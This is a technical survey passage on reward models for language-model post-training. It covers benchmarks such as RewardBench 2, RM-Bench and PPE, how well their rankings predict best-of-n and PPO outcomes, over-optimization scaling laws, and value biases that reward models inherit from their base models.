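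Closed laboratories disclose even less. Interconnects' description of the common recipe of 2024 drew on reports from Meta, NVIDIA and Apple, but relied on rumours about OpenAI's and Anthropic's synthetic data. NVIDIA's detailed accounts of its judges don't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek do now.

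## Benchmarks that rank reward models, and whether the rankings predict results

A developer who wants to reuse an existing reward model can choose from dozens of public ones, and a training run with each would cost far too much. Benchmarks offer a cheaper test that doesn't require training a policy. Researchers collect prompts and responses whose relative quality they already know, score every response with the reward model, and count how often the better response gets the highest score. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes to run on RewardBench 2, the benchmark this section covers in most detail. The resulting accuracy is useful only if it correlates with good results in the developer's intended use, and several research groups have studied whether it does.

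### The first benchmarks

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released the first public benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets a point if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Some pairs differ only in a small, checkable flaw, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. Three of the top five models on the first leaderboard were policies trained with DPO and used as scorers.

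Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected that such benchmarks often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. In their example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

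GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses in RM-Bench, both right and wrong, though most of the harmful ones came from a model without safety training. Each response has three versions, one short, one detailed, and one detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 over 1,327 prompts. In the three "easy" comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong response is more elaborate. The best reward model at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. High accuracy on the hard comparisons isn't enough to show that a model ignores style. The language model SOLAR 10.7B got 69.4%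 of them right but only 57.5% of the easy ones, so it probably had the opposite bias, towards short answers.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to be closer to how developers use reward models. The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same language model. It shows how the quality of the selected answer changes as the number of responses the reward model chooses from grows from 1 to 32. On coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers when they had more to choose from.

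RMB, another benchmark from 2024, was designed to be broad. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that it has 25,845 test items from 49 kinds of real use. A language model acting as judge produced its labels, so a high score means agreement with that judge. Researchers still use all of these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports results on RM-Bench, PPE, RMB and RewardBench 2.

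### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 in 2025 partly because most earlier benchmarks borrowed their prompts from tests that developers also use to grade finished policies. This overlap alone can make a reward model's benchmark score match the later results. About 70% of the new prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users had asked a chatbot. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty common tests and found no overlap, then cut the set from about 3,000 to 1,865. The responses come from 20 models or from people.

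| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | How the researchers checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often deep in the text | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then by hand |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote over sampled answers, then by hand |
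| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the guidelines say to refuse | Written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | By hand, for the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They fall outside the set of valid answers | By hand |

In the first five domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if the right one scores highest, so random guessing scores 25%. This is harder than a single comparison. A reward model that scores the right response above any given wrong one 80% of the time would get only 51% of the items right if its errors were independent ($0.8^3$), and somewhat more if they cluster on the same prompts. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

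Ties prompts have several equally good answers. The example in the paper is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two tests. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose two reward models, P and Q, give these scores, with the other four colors falling between red and indigo:

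| Answer | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Blue | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Indigo | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wednesday (wrong) | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Both pass the first test because indigo, the lowest-scoring right answer, scores higher than pink, the highest-scoring wrong one. P also passes the second test, because its gap between indigo and pink (1.2) is larger than its spread from red to indigo (0.8). Q fails the second test, with a gap of 0.2 and a spread of 1.8.

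The difference would matter in reinforcement learning. With a KL coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy under P produces "red" 2.2 times as often as "indigo", and "indigo" 3.3 times as often as "pink". Training on Q would mostly teach the policy to produce "red", because the best policy under Q produces "red" six times as often as "indigo", but "indigo" only 1.2 times as often as "pink".

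Ties is the only domain where the result depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the result of either test, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't matter here. For the same reason, Ties can't detect a reward model whose scores are all nearly equal, the case where theory predicts slow learning.

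### Who scores well

The highest score in the 2025 paper was 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, scored 79.5 as a judge. Malik and colleagues prompted judges either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each from 1 to 10, and kept the better result. When rating, the judges often gave several responses the same score.

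The average scores obscure differences in what each model does well. Gemini led on math, scoring 89.8 to the Skywork model's 77.6, but the Skywork model scored 98.4 on Focus to Gemini's 80.5. A developer choosing between solutions to physics problems would have done better with Gemini, although it ranked only fifth overall.

General models have improved a great deal since then, so the 79.5 is a poor guide to how well a current one would judge. The Skywork score is less dated. *Skill-RM* (2026), which proposes a method for language-model judges, still listed this reward model at 84.1 in June 2026, well ahead of the other scalar models in its comparison. Small leads are weak evidence that one model is better, because some domains have so few prompts that sampling error alone puts a margin of about two points either way on an average of 84. Second place in the 2025 table was exactly two points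 behind first.

Some labels also depend on a policy choice that a developer may not share. In one Safety item, a user asks for instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark labels refusal as the correct response. The researchers took their guidelines from an existing set and removed the most disputed categories, but if a developer would rather give the instructions with a warning about infection, a reward model that matches this preference will get a lower Safety score on such prompts.

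### Predicting best-of-n results

To test whether the ranking predicts results in use, Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-16 sampling, in which each of 113 reward models was used to select one of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual knowledge, general reasoning and chat. The reward models' average results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor, and Math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

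The match is good, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers also tried three stronger policies but dropped them because so many of the 16 responses were already correct that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. The ranking is therefore most informative for a policy that still makes many mistakes. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. In the smaller group that the researchers later used for reinforcement learning, 14 reward models scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. Among these 14, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is about 0.65, calculated from the published figures. A developer choosing among good reward models faces a range of quality more like that of these 14.

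A test on counseling conversations gave a similar figure. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark based on cognitive behavioral therapy, had reward models choose replies written by four policies. It scored the chosen replies by their similarity to a reference counselor's, which is a crude measure of quality because a good reply can use other words. The rank correlation with these scores was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values correspond to about nine reward models, far too few to separate the two figures. PRMB may predict results better, but RewardBench 2 was already a reasonable guide.

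### Reinforcement learning and the starting model

Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same policy against 17 of their own reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before training. Training it with DPO instead, on the preference data used to train most of the reward models, raised the average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
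| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on the Tulu preference data with or without other data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor scorers, including some trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained only on another dataset | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

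In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the results after PPO differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, near the bottom of that group, and that policy beat DPO by only 0.4 points. Among decent reward models, a higher benchmark score doesn't seem to lead to a better policy in this setup. A very low score can still signal a poor result, since the policy's score fell to 38.0 with the worst reward model.

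The reward model in the last row has the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, but the gains from PPO are small. One comparison points fairly clearly to the starting model as the cause. The researchers trained two reward models with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, one starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Switching to Llama raised the benchmark score from 68.0 to 72.6 and the best-of-16 score from 53.8 to 56.4. However, it lowered the score after PPO from 60.4 to 54.5, barely above the policy's score before PPO. Another reward model scored 22.1 on the benchmark, which is worse than guessing, and produced a policy that scored 54.2.

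Malik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of *lineage*, meaning that the reward model and the policy descend from different models. The models here were still closely related, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both made from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in how Ai2 and Meta trained it afterwards. The training data can also be mismatched. The two reward models in the third row started from Tulu but were trained only on another dataset, with prompts unlike those used in PPO, and they too did worse than every reward model in the first row. Similarly, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts predicted training gains less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

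The experiment doesn't explain why lineage should matter so much. One clue comes from a test in which the researchers scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked responses from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did, but this tendency seems too small to explain a six-point loss. A difference in the scale of the scores could also contribute, since it acts like a change in the KL coefficient. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but that change would correct for a difference in scale of only about 1.5 times. They also used only one policy. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with Llama as the policy, where the Llama reward models should do best.

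Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and result after PPO, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72. Without the three poor scorers in the second row, it is −0.72, so whether the benchmark appears to predict reinforcement learning results well or backwards depends on those three models. Changing the benchmark wouldn't help much, because scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE have correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores across the 17 models. On the original RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine in the first row, but all five produced worse policies.

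Across the same 14 reward models, best-of-16 results and PPO results have a correlation of about −0.5, so no single benchmark ranking can predict both well.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint (the trained network). For reinforcement learning, this means training a new reward model with the same preference data and settings, but starting from the developer's own policy. As with Meta's retraining in rounds, the developer reuses the annotations but repeats the training computation, here for each new family of policies.

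Not everyone follows this advice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B unmodified to score its policy's responses to 75,815 prompts, with a length penalty, and its developers released the resulting model. Razin and colleagues also got gains from public reward models that had no particular connection with the policy. So a ready-made checkpoint can work, but neither case shows whether a reward model built from the policy's own starting point would have worked better.

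In an earlier and much smaller test with PPO, Liu, Yao and colleagues took four reward models trained on different datasets and compared their accuracy on RM-Bench with the results of policies that other researchers had trained against them. The policies were tested on mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-value of 0.07 is consistent with twelve data points, which would be four reward models on three kinds of task. Those points wouldn't be independent, because each reward model would supply three of them. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because answers to coding questions tend to look alike. Even with a reason behind them, such choices make a moderate correlation easier to find.

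### When the best reward models label data

Frick and colleagues reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. They call their test RLHF, but they trained the policies with DPO, so the result is evidence about using reward models to label data rather than as a signal for reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same rank used for all nine reward models. Training on the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies. The researchers put these policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, together with some unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190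 votes from people who didn't know which model had written each response.

The policy trained on labels from Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216. The starting model, before this training, scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly lower than the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. The lowest score, 1172, came from using Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA had released for this kind of work. The choice of reward model determined whether labelling helped, but the effect was modest. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means that people would prefer it about 56% of the time.

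A negative correlation among nine models chosen for their high scores is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their benchmark scores vary little and the small differences can easily be noise or the result of tuning to the benchmark. With nine models, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The safer conclusion is that RewardBench had stopped distinguishing between good reward models. Still, the pattern matches what Malik and colleagues later found with PPO, where the mismatched reward models had the highest RewardBench scores.

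PPE's own measures did better, with a correlation of 0.77. That figure also rests on nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had compared many measures on many kinds of prompt, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. Their most useful finding may be that a reward model's results on its weaker categories predicted the policy's success better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. If they are right, a developer should look at the lowest domain scores before the overall rank.

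### Newer tests of usefulness

In general benchmarks, the same response counts as better for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and one that avoided it. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

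Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate of the reward models and judges, with 75.94% in its best category. In the main test, the reward models received only the question and the two responses, and nothing about the user, so they could do better than guessing only where personal wishes overlapped with general quality. The two overlapped somewhat, since human raters also scored the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Giving the reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate, because they had never learned to use such information. When Gemini received the list itself, it was right 98–99% of the time, so the items have clear answers once the user's wishes are known.

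Ma and colleagues then used six scalar reward models to improve a very small policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model graded the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older sets of personalized comparisons. Ma and colleagues consider their benchmark a faithful predictor on this basis, but with six reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They point out that each accuracy figure is based on about a thousand items per category, which makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

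InternLM2-1.8B came last on the benchmark, with accuracies of 48.5% to 59%, yet it gave the second-best results in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without this model, the correlation for best-of-16 would be 0.70. The Skywork model that leads the 2025 table of RewardBench 2 came fifth of six in best-of-16 and fourth in PPO. InternLM2-7B came first in both uses, and the larger InternLM2-20B came last in both. The 7B version had also clearly beaten the 20B version in Frick and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena, 1204 to 1173, although it scores slightly lower on RM-Bench. Two teams thus found the 7B version better with different policies and different uses, and choosing between the two models by size or RM-Bench score would have been wrong both times.

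For judges that explain their verdicts, *R-Align* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also checks whether the judge's reasons are sound. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. The stricter score had a correlation of 0.95. The same trend appeared with RewardBench 2 and with PPE's human votes. The stricter score is a promising way to separate judges with similar accuracy, and it makes sense that a judge with bad reasons would fail on new responses. It can't be used for scalar reward models, which don't give reasons.

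### Contamination, saturation and tuning

A public benchmark becomes less useful once its prompts appear in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the Skywork developers removed 4,957 pairs from their preference data after finding that the pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The cleaned dataset has about 80,000 pairs, and many other teams have trained on it or its predecessor. New prompts, like those in RewardBench 2, protect against such overlap. On that benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from before the clean-up scored 75.8 and the later version scored 75.3, so the overlap gave little or no advantage there.

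Developers can also tune to a benchmark without copying any of its prompts, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Malik and colleagues found signs of this. Scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated closely for reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models, as one would expect if those developers had been tuning to the old benchmark.

Benchmarks for reward models have saturated quickly. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.0 on the original RewardBench but only 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The best average on RM-Bench was 70.1 when it was released in 2024, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists two later Skywork models at 92.8 and 96.0. The second Skywork model gets 93.5% of the hard comparisons right, while the best model of 2024 scored below chance on them. Some of this must be real progress, because a reward model that simply favored one style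 would get many comparisons wrong when the worse response had that style. But RM-Bench can now do little to distinguish the best reward models from one another.

Reward models still have some room to improve on RewardBench 2, mostly in precise instruction following, where the leading model scored 66.3. The benchmark's prompts were unseen when Ai2 released them, but the longer they are public, the more likely it is that models have trained on them. PPE has an advantage here because its developers can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena when the old ones become too widely known.

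### Choosing by purpose

A benchmark ranking is a good first filter for choosing a best-of-n reward model, especially if the developer uses the ranking for the domain closest to the task. A small test on the policy's own responses is a useful next step, and it takes only a few hundred scoring calls where the right answers are known. Rejection sampling within each prompt also selects among responses to the same prompt, so the ranking should carry over, although none of these studies tested this by fine-tuning a policy on the selected responses.

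In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who helped build RewardBench 2, recommended it for choosing models for data filtering as well as for selection at answer time. The published experiments cover only selection. None of these benchmarks tests whether scores are comparable across prompts, which a filter with a single threshold requires. PPE comes closest, with a measure of how well a single cutoff separates correct from incorrect answers. But before calculating it, Frick and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes the differences between prompts that such a filter depends on.

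For reinforcement learning, benchmark rankings are useful for ruling out bad reward models but not for choosing the best of the good ones. A reward model with a middling score that was built from the same starting model as the policy seems a better choice than the top-ranked reward model from another model family.

Comparing two language models requires the least accuracy per response, because errors partly cancel over many prompts. PPE tests this use directly by ranking 20 language models with each reward model and comparing the result with the ranking from human votes. Athene-RM-70B agreed with people on 67% of individual comparisons, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. Starling-RM-34B agreed on 63% and had a correlation of 0.81. Scores on this measure were almost unrelated to how well the reward models labelled DPO data, so a developer can't use it to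 choose one for training. If a reward model favors text from its own model family, that bias won't cancel over more prompts, so a developer comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model should avoid a reward model built from either family.

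## Controlled experiments on transfer, over-optimization and shared errors

Controlled experiments change one thing at a time: which policy's outputs the scorer rates, how strongly a system selects for high scores, or whether the same scorer also evaluates the result.

### Guiding agents that the scorer never saw in training

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a scorer trained on one model's outputs can guide another model. Its system splits each question among several agents, all copies of one language model with different instructions. For school-level word problems, a reader extracts the facts, a planner proposes steps, a solver carries them out and a verifier gives the final answer. The scorer, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, rates the conversation after each message, so a search can drop a bad plan before the solver works on it.

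To value intermediate messages without human labels, the researchers ran 40 search simulations per training question with agents built on Qwen2.5 1.5B, sampling up to three alternative messages at each turn. A message's value was the average outcome of the runs that passed through it, counting a correct final answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. For example, a message that led to a correct answer in three runs out of four had a value of 0.5. The researchers then paired better and worse messages written at the same point in a conversation and trained the scorer on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

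The transfer test replaced the Qwen agents with Llama 3.2 3B, which has a different tokenizer and training corpus, and left the scorer unchanged. The baseline used the same search but ranked messages by the probability the agent itself assigned to them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and a test of logical reading (LogiQA).

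| Test | Qwen agents, baseline | Qwen agents, with scorer | Llama agents, baseline | Llama agents, with scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 82.9 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| LogiQA | 36.5 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 46.1 |

With the Llama agents, the scorer improved results by 8.7 to 13.0 points. On three of the tests, this was nearly as much as with the Qwen agents it was trained on. On GSM8K the gain fell by almost half, and the guided Llama agents scored below the guided Qwen agents, although Llama does better than Qwen without any search. The scorer had perhaps learned to recognize errors specific to Qwen on such problems. Overall, changing the questions reduced the gain more than changing the agents did. A scorer trained on one test and used on the related one (GSM8K and MATH, or MMLU and LogiQA) lost between 41%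 and 46% of its gain each time.

Yazdani and colleagues didn't train a scorer on Llama's own messages, so we don't know how much better such a scorer would do. Reusing an existing scorer avoided that training, which takes up to 576 GPU-hours on their hardware.

Guiding a search is an easier test than reinforcement learning, though, because the agents never change. The scorer only chooses among messages they would have written anyway, which often include a correct answer. In the baseline search with Qwen agents on GSM8K, the top-ranked answer was right 62.5% of the time, but at least one of the top five was right 82.1% of the time. A better ranking is enough to capture most of that difference.

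The selection pressure is also light. One version of the search samples five messages at each of four turns and keeps the best, which moves the distribution of conversations by at most $4(\log 5 - \tfrac{4}{5}) \approx 3.2$ nats. With the Llama agents on GSM8K, that version raised accuracy from 58.4% to 74.6%. If the scorer overrates a message, the error affects only that question, whereas reinforcement learning would train the policy to repeat it on other prompts. This successful transfer is therefore compatible with the performance loss that Malik and colleagues saw in PPO when the reward model came from a different starting model.

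### How hard a system can push on one reward model

Finding the point at which optimization starts to reduce quality takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way. (Razin and colleagues later used ArmoRM in the same role.)

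The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and quality returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance.

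Overshooting the peak is much easier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, even though those ratios look similar. If best-of-n reaches its peak at 100 responses, this curve implies that it would keep three quarters of its peak gain at about 9,300 responses and lose all of it at about five million. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose 39% of its peak gain by step 2,000 and all of it by about step 2,700.

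Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, but this doesn't make best-of-n the better method. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked alike, with a somewhat higher peak for reinforcement learning. Because the methods differ so much in KL divergence, a safe KL limit found for one use of a reward model is a poor guide to the limit for another. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

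The results for different policies are more encouraging for reuse. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started out better and gained less. But this comparison covers only two sizes from one model family. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 1B collapsed under InternLM2, which shows that policies can react very differently.

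The same curve gives a rough price for keeping a reward model frozen. If a developer splits a run of total length $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

At the distance where a single frozen model would peak, two rounds would raise the gain by 69%. This prediction assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round and the distances can be summed. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, but it is consistent with Anthropic's and Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons as the policy improves.

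There is some evidence that the best-of-n curve is predictive, because the researchers chose it from data on up to 1,000 responses and it then fit data on up to 60,000. But the experiment is now four years old, all the models were from the GPT-3 series, and the proxies shared an architecture with the gold model. The labels also had no noise, and the setup doesn't capture how real annotators disagree with one another and sometimes prefer answers that only look right.

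### Later experiments on best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, the gain is at most

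$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average a share $p$ of them is relevant to the prompt, so the data can't support a choice among more than about $2pM$ candidates. Beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, the data can't guide further optimization, so the bound implies that quality will stop rising, but not that it will fall.

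The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 57% for $M$ itself. These results support strongly diminishing returns much more firmly than they support the exact formula.

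They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 responses according to their scores, and found the same pattern. But unlike a long training run, reweighting a fixed sample can't produce new responses or move a policy by more than $\log 8192 \approx 9$ nats.

Best-of-n can over-optimize much sooner than the 2022 curves might suggest. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 answers per question and used an open reward model to choose one. On GSM8K, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

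Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. Its predictions $P(x,y)$ are close to the true activations $T(x,y)$ for familiar text and worse for unfamiliar text, so the error can serve as a penalty:

$$r_{\mathrm{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

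The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares three ways of choosing an answer.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best $n$ | GSM8K, $n = 512$ | BIG-Bench Hard, best $n$ | BIG-Bench Hard, $n = 512$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

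The penalty worked well on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, results were best when the reward model was ignored and the most familiar answer was returned. Although the penalty network was trained only on GSM8K prompts, it transferred to this new kind of question better than the reward model did.

Format may explain some of this. In one of the researchers' examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and also left out the required line with the final number. The accuracies on MATH may also reflect format. Answers selected by the reward model were right on at most 11.5% of the questions, while Yazdani and colleagues measured 24.4% for the same language model answering once. The prompts and the rules for extracting answers differed, but a selection method that favours answers in a readable format would look good in either case.

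The penalty takes about as much computation as a second reward model call. Stopping at a smaller $n$ uses less computation. On GSM8K, choosing the best $n$ would have avoided the whole decline and come within 3.3 points of the penalized method. Finding the best $n$ requires only a modest set of questions with known answers.

Older remedies keep the selected answers close to the policy's usual output. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes two versions, which penalize either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move between responses. The Wasserstein version compares every pair of responses, which means 130,816 comparisons for 512 responses. Yu and colleagues object that limits on the whole distribution penalize unusual answers whether they are good or bad. The 2025 paper also cites an earlier experiment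 in which best-of-n results declined beyond 16 responses when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Real annotators disagree at about that rate, so a developer shouldn't assume that a few dozen samples are safe.

### Biases from the base model

A second reward model can check the first only if their errors differ. Training them on different preference data may not be enough, because reward models also inherit biases from the language model they start from.

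Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This finds the highest-scoring one-token answer without sampling. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as about agency (success, skill, freedom) or communion (love, family, friendship).

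Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones, which ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they still favored communion, but less strongly. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiar words.

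The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before any instruction tuning. To test whether preference training removes this difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. In a series of runs on another dataset, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen still differed clearly from both after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved the bias as well.

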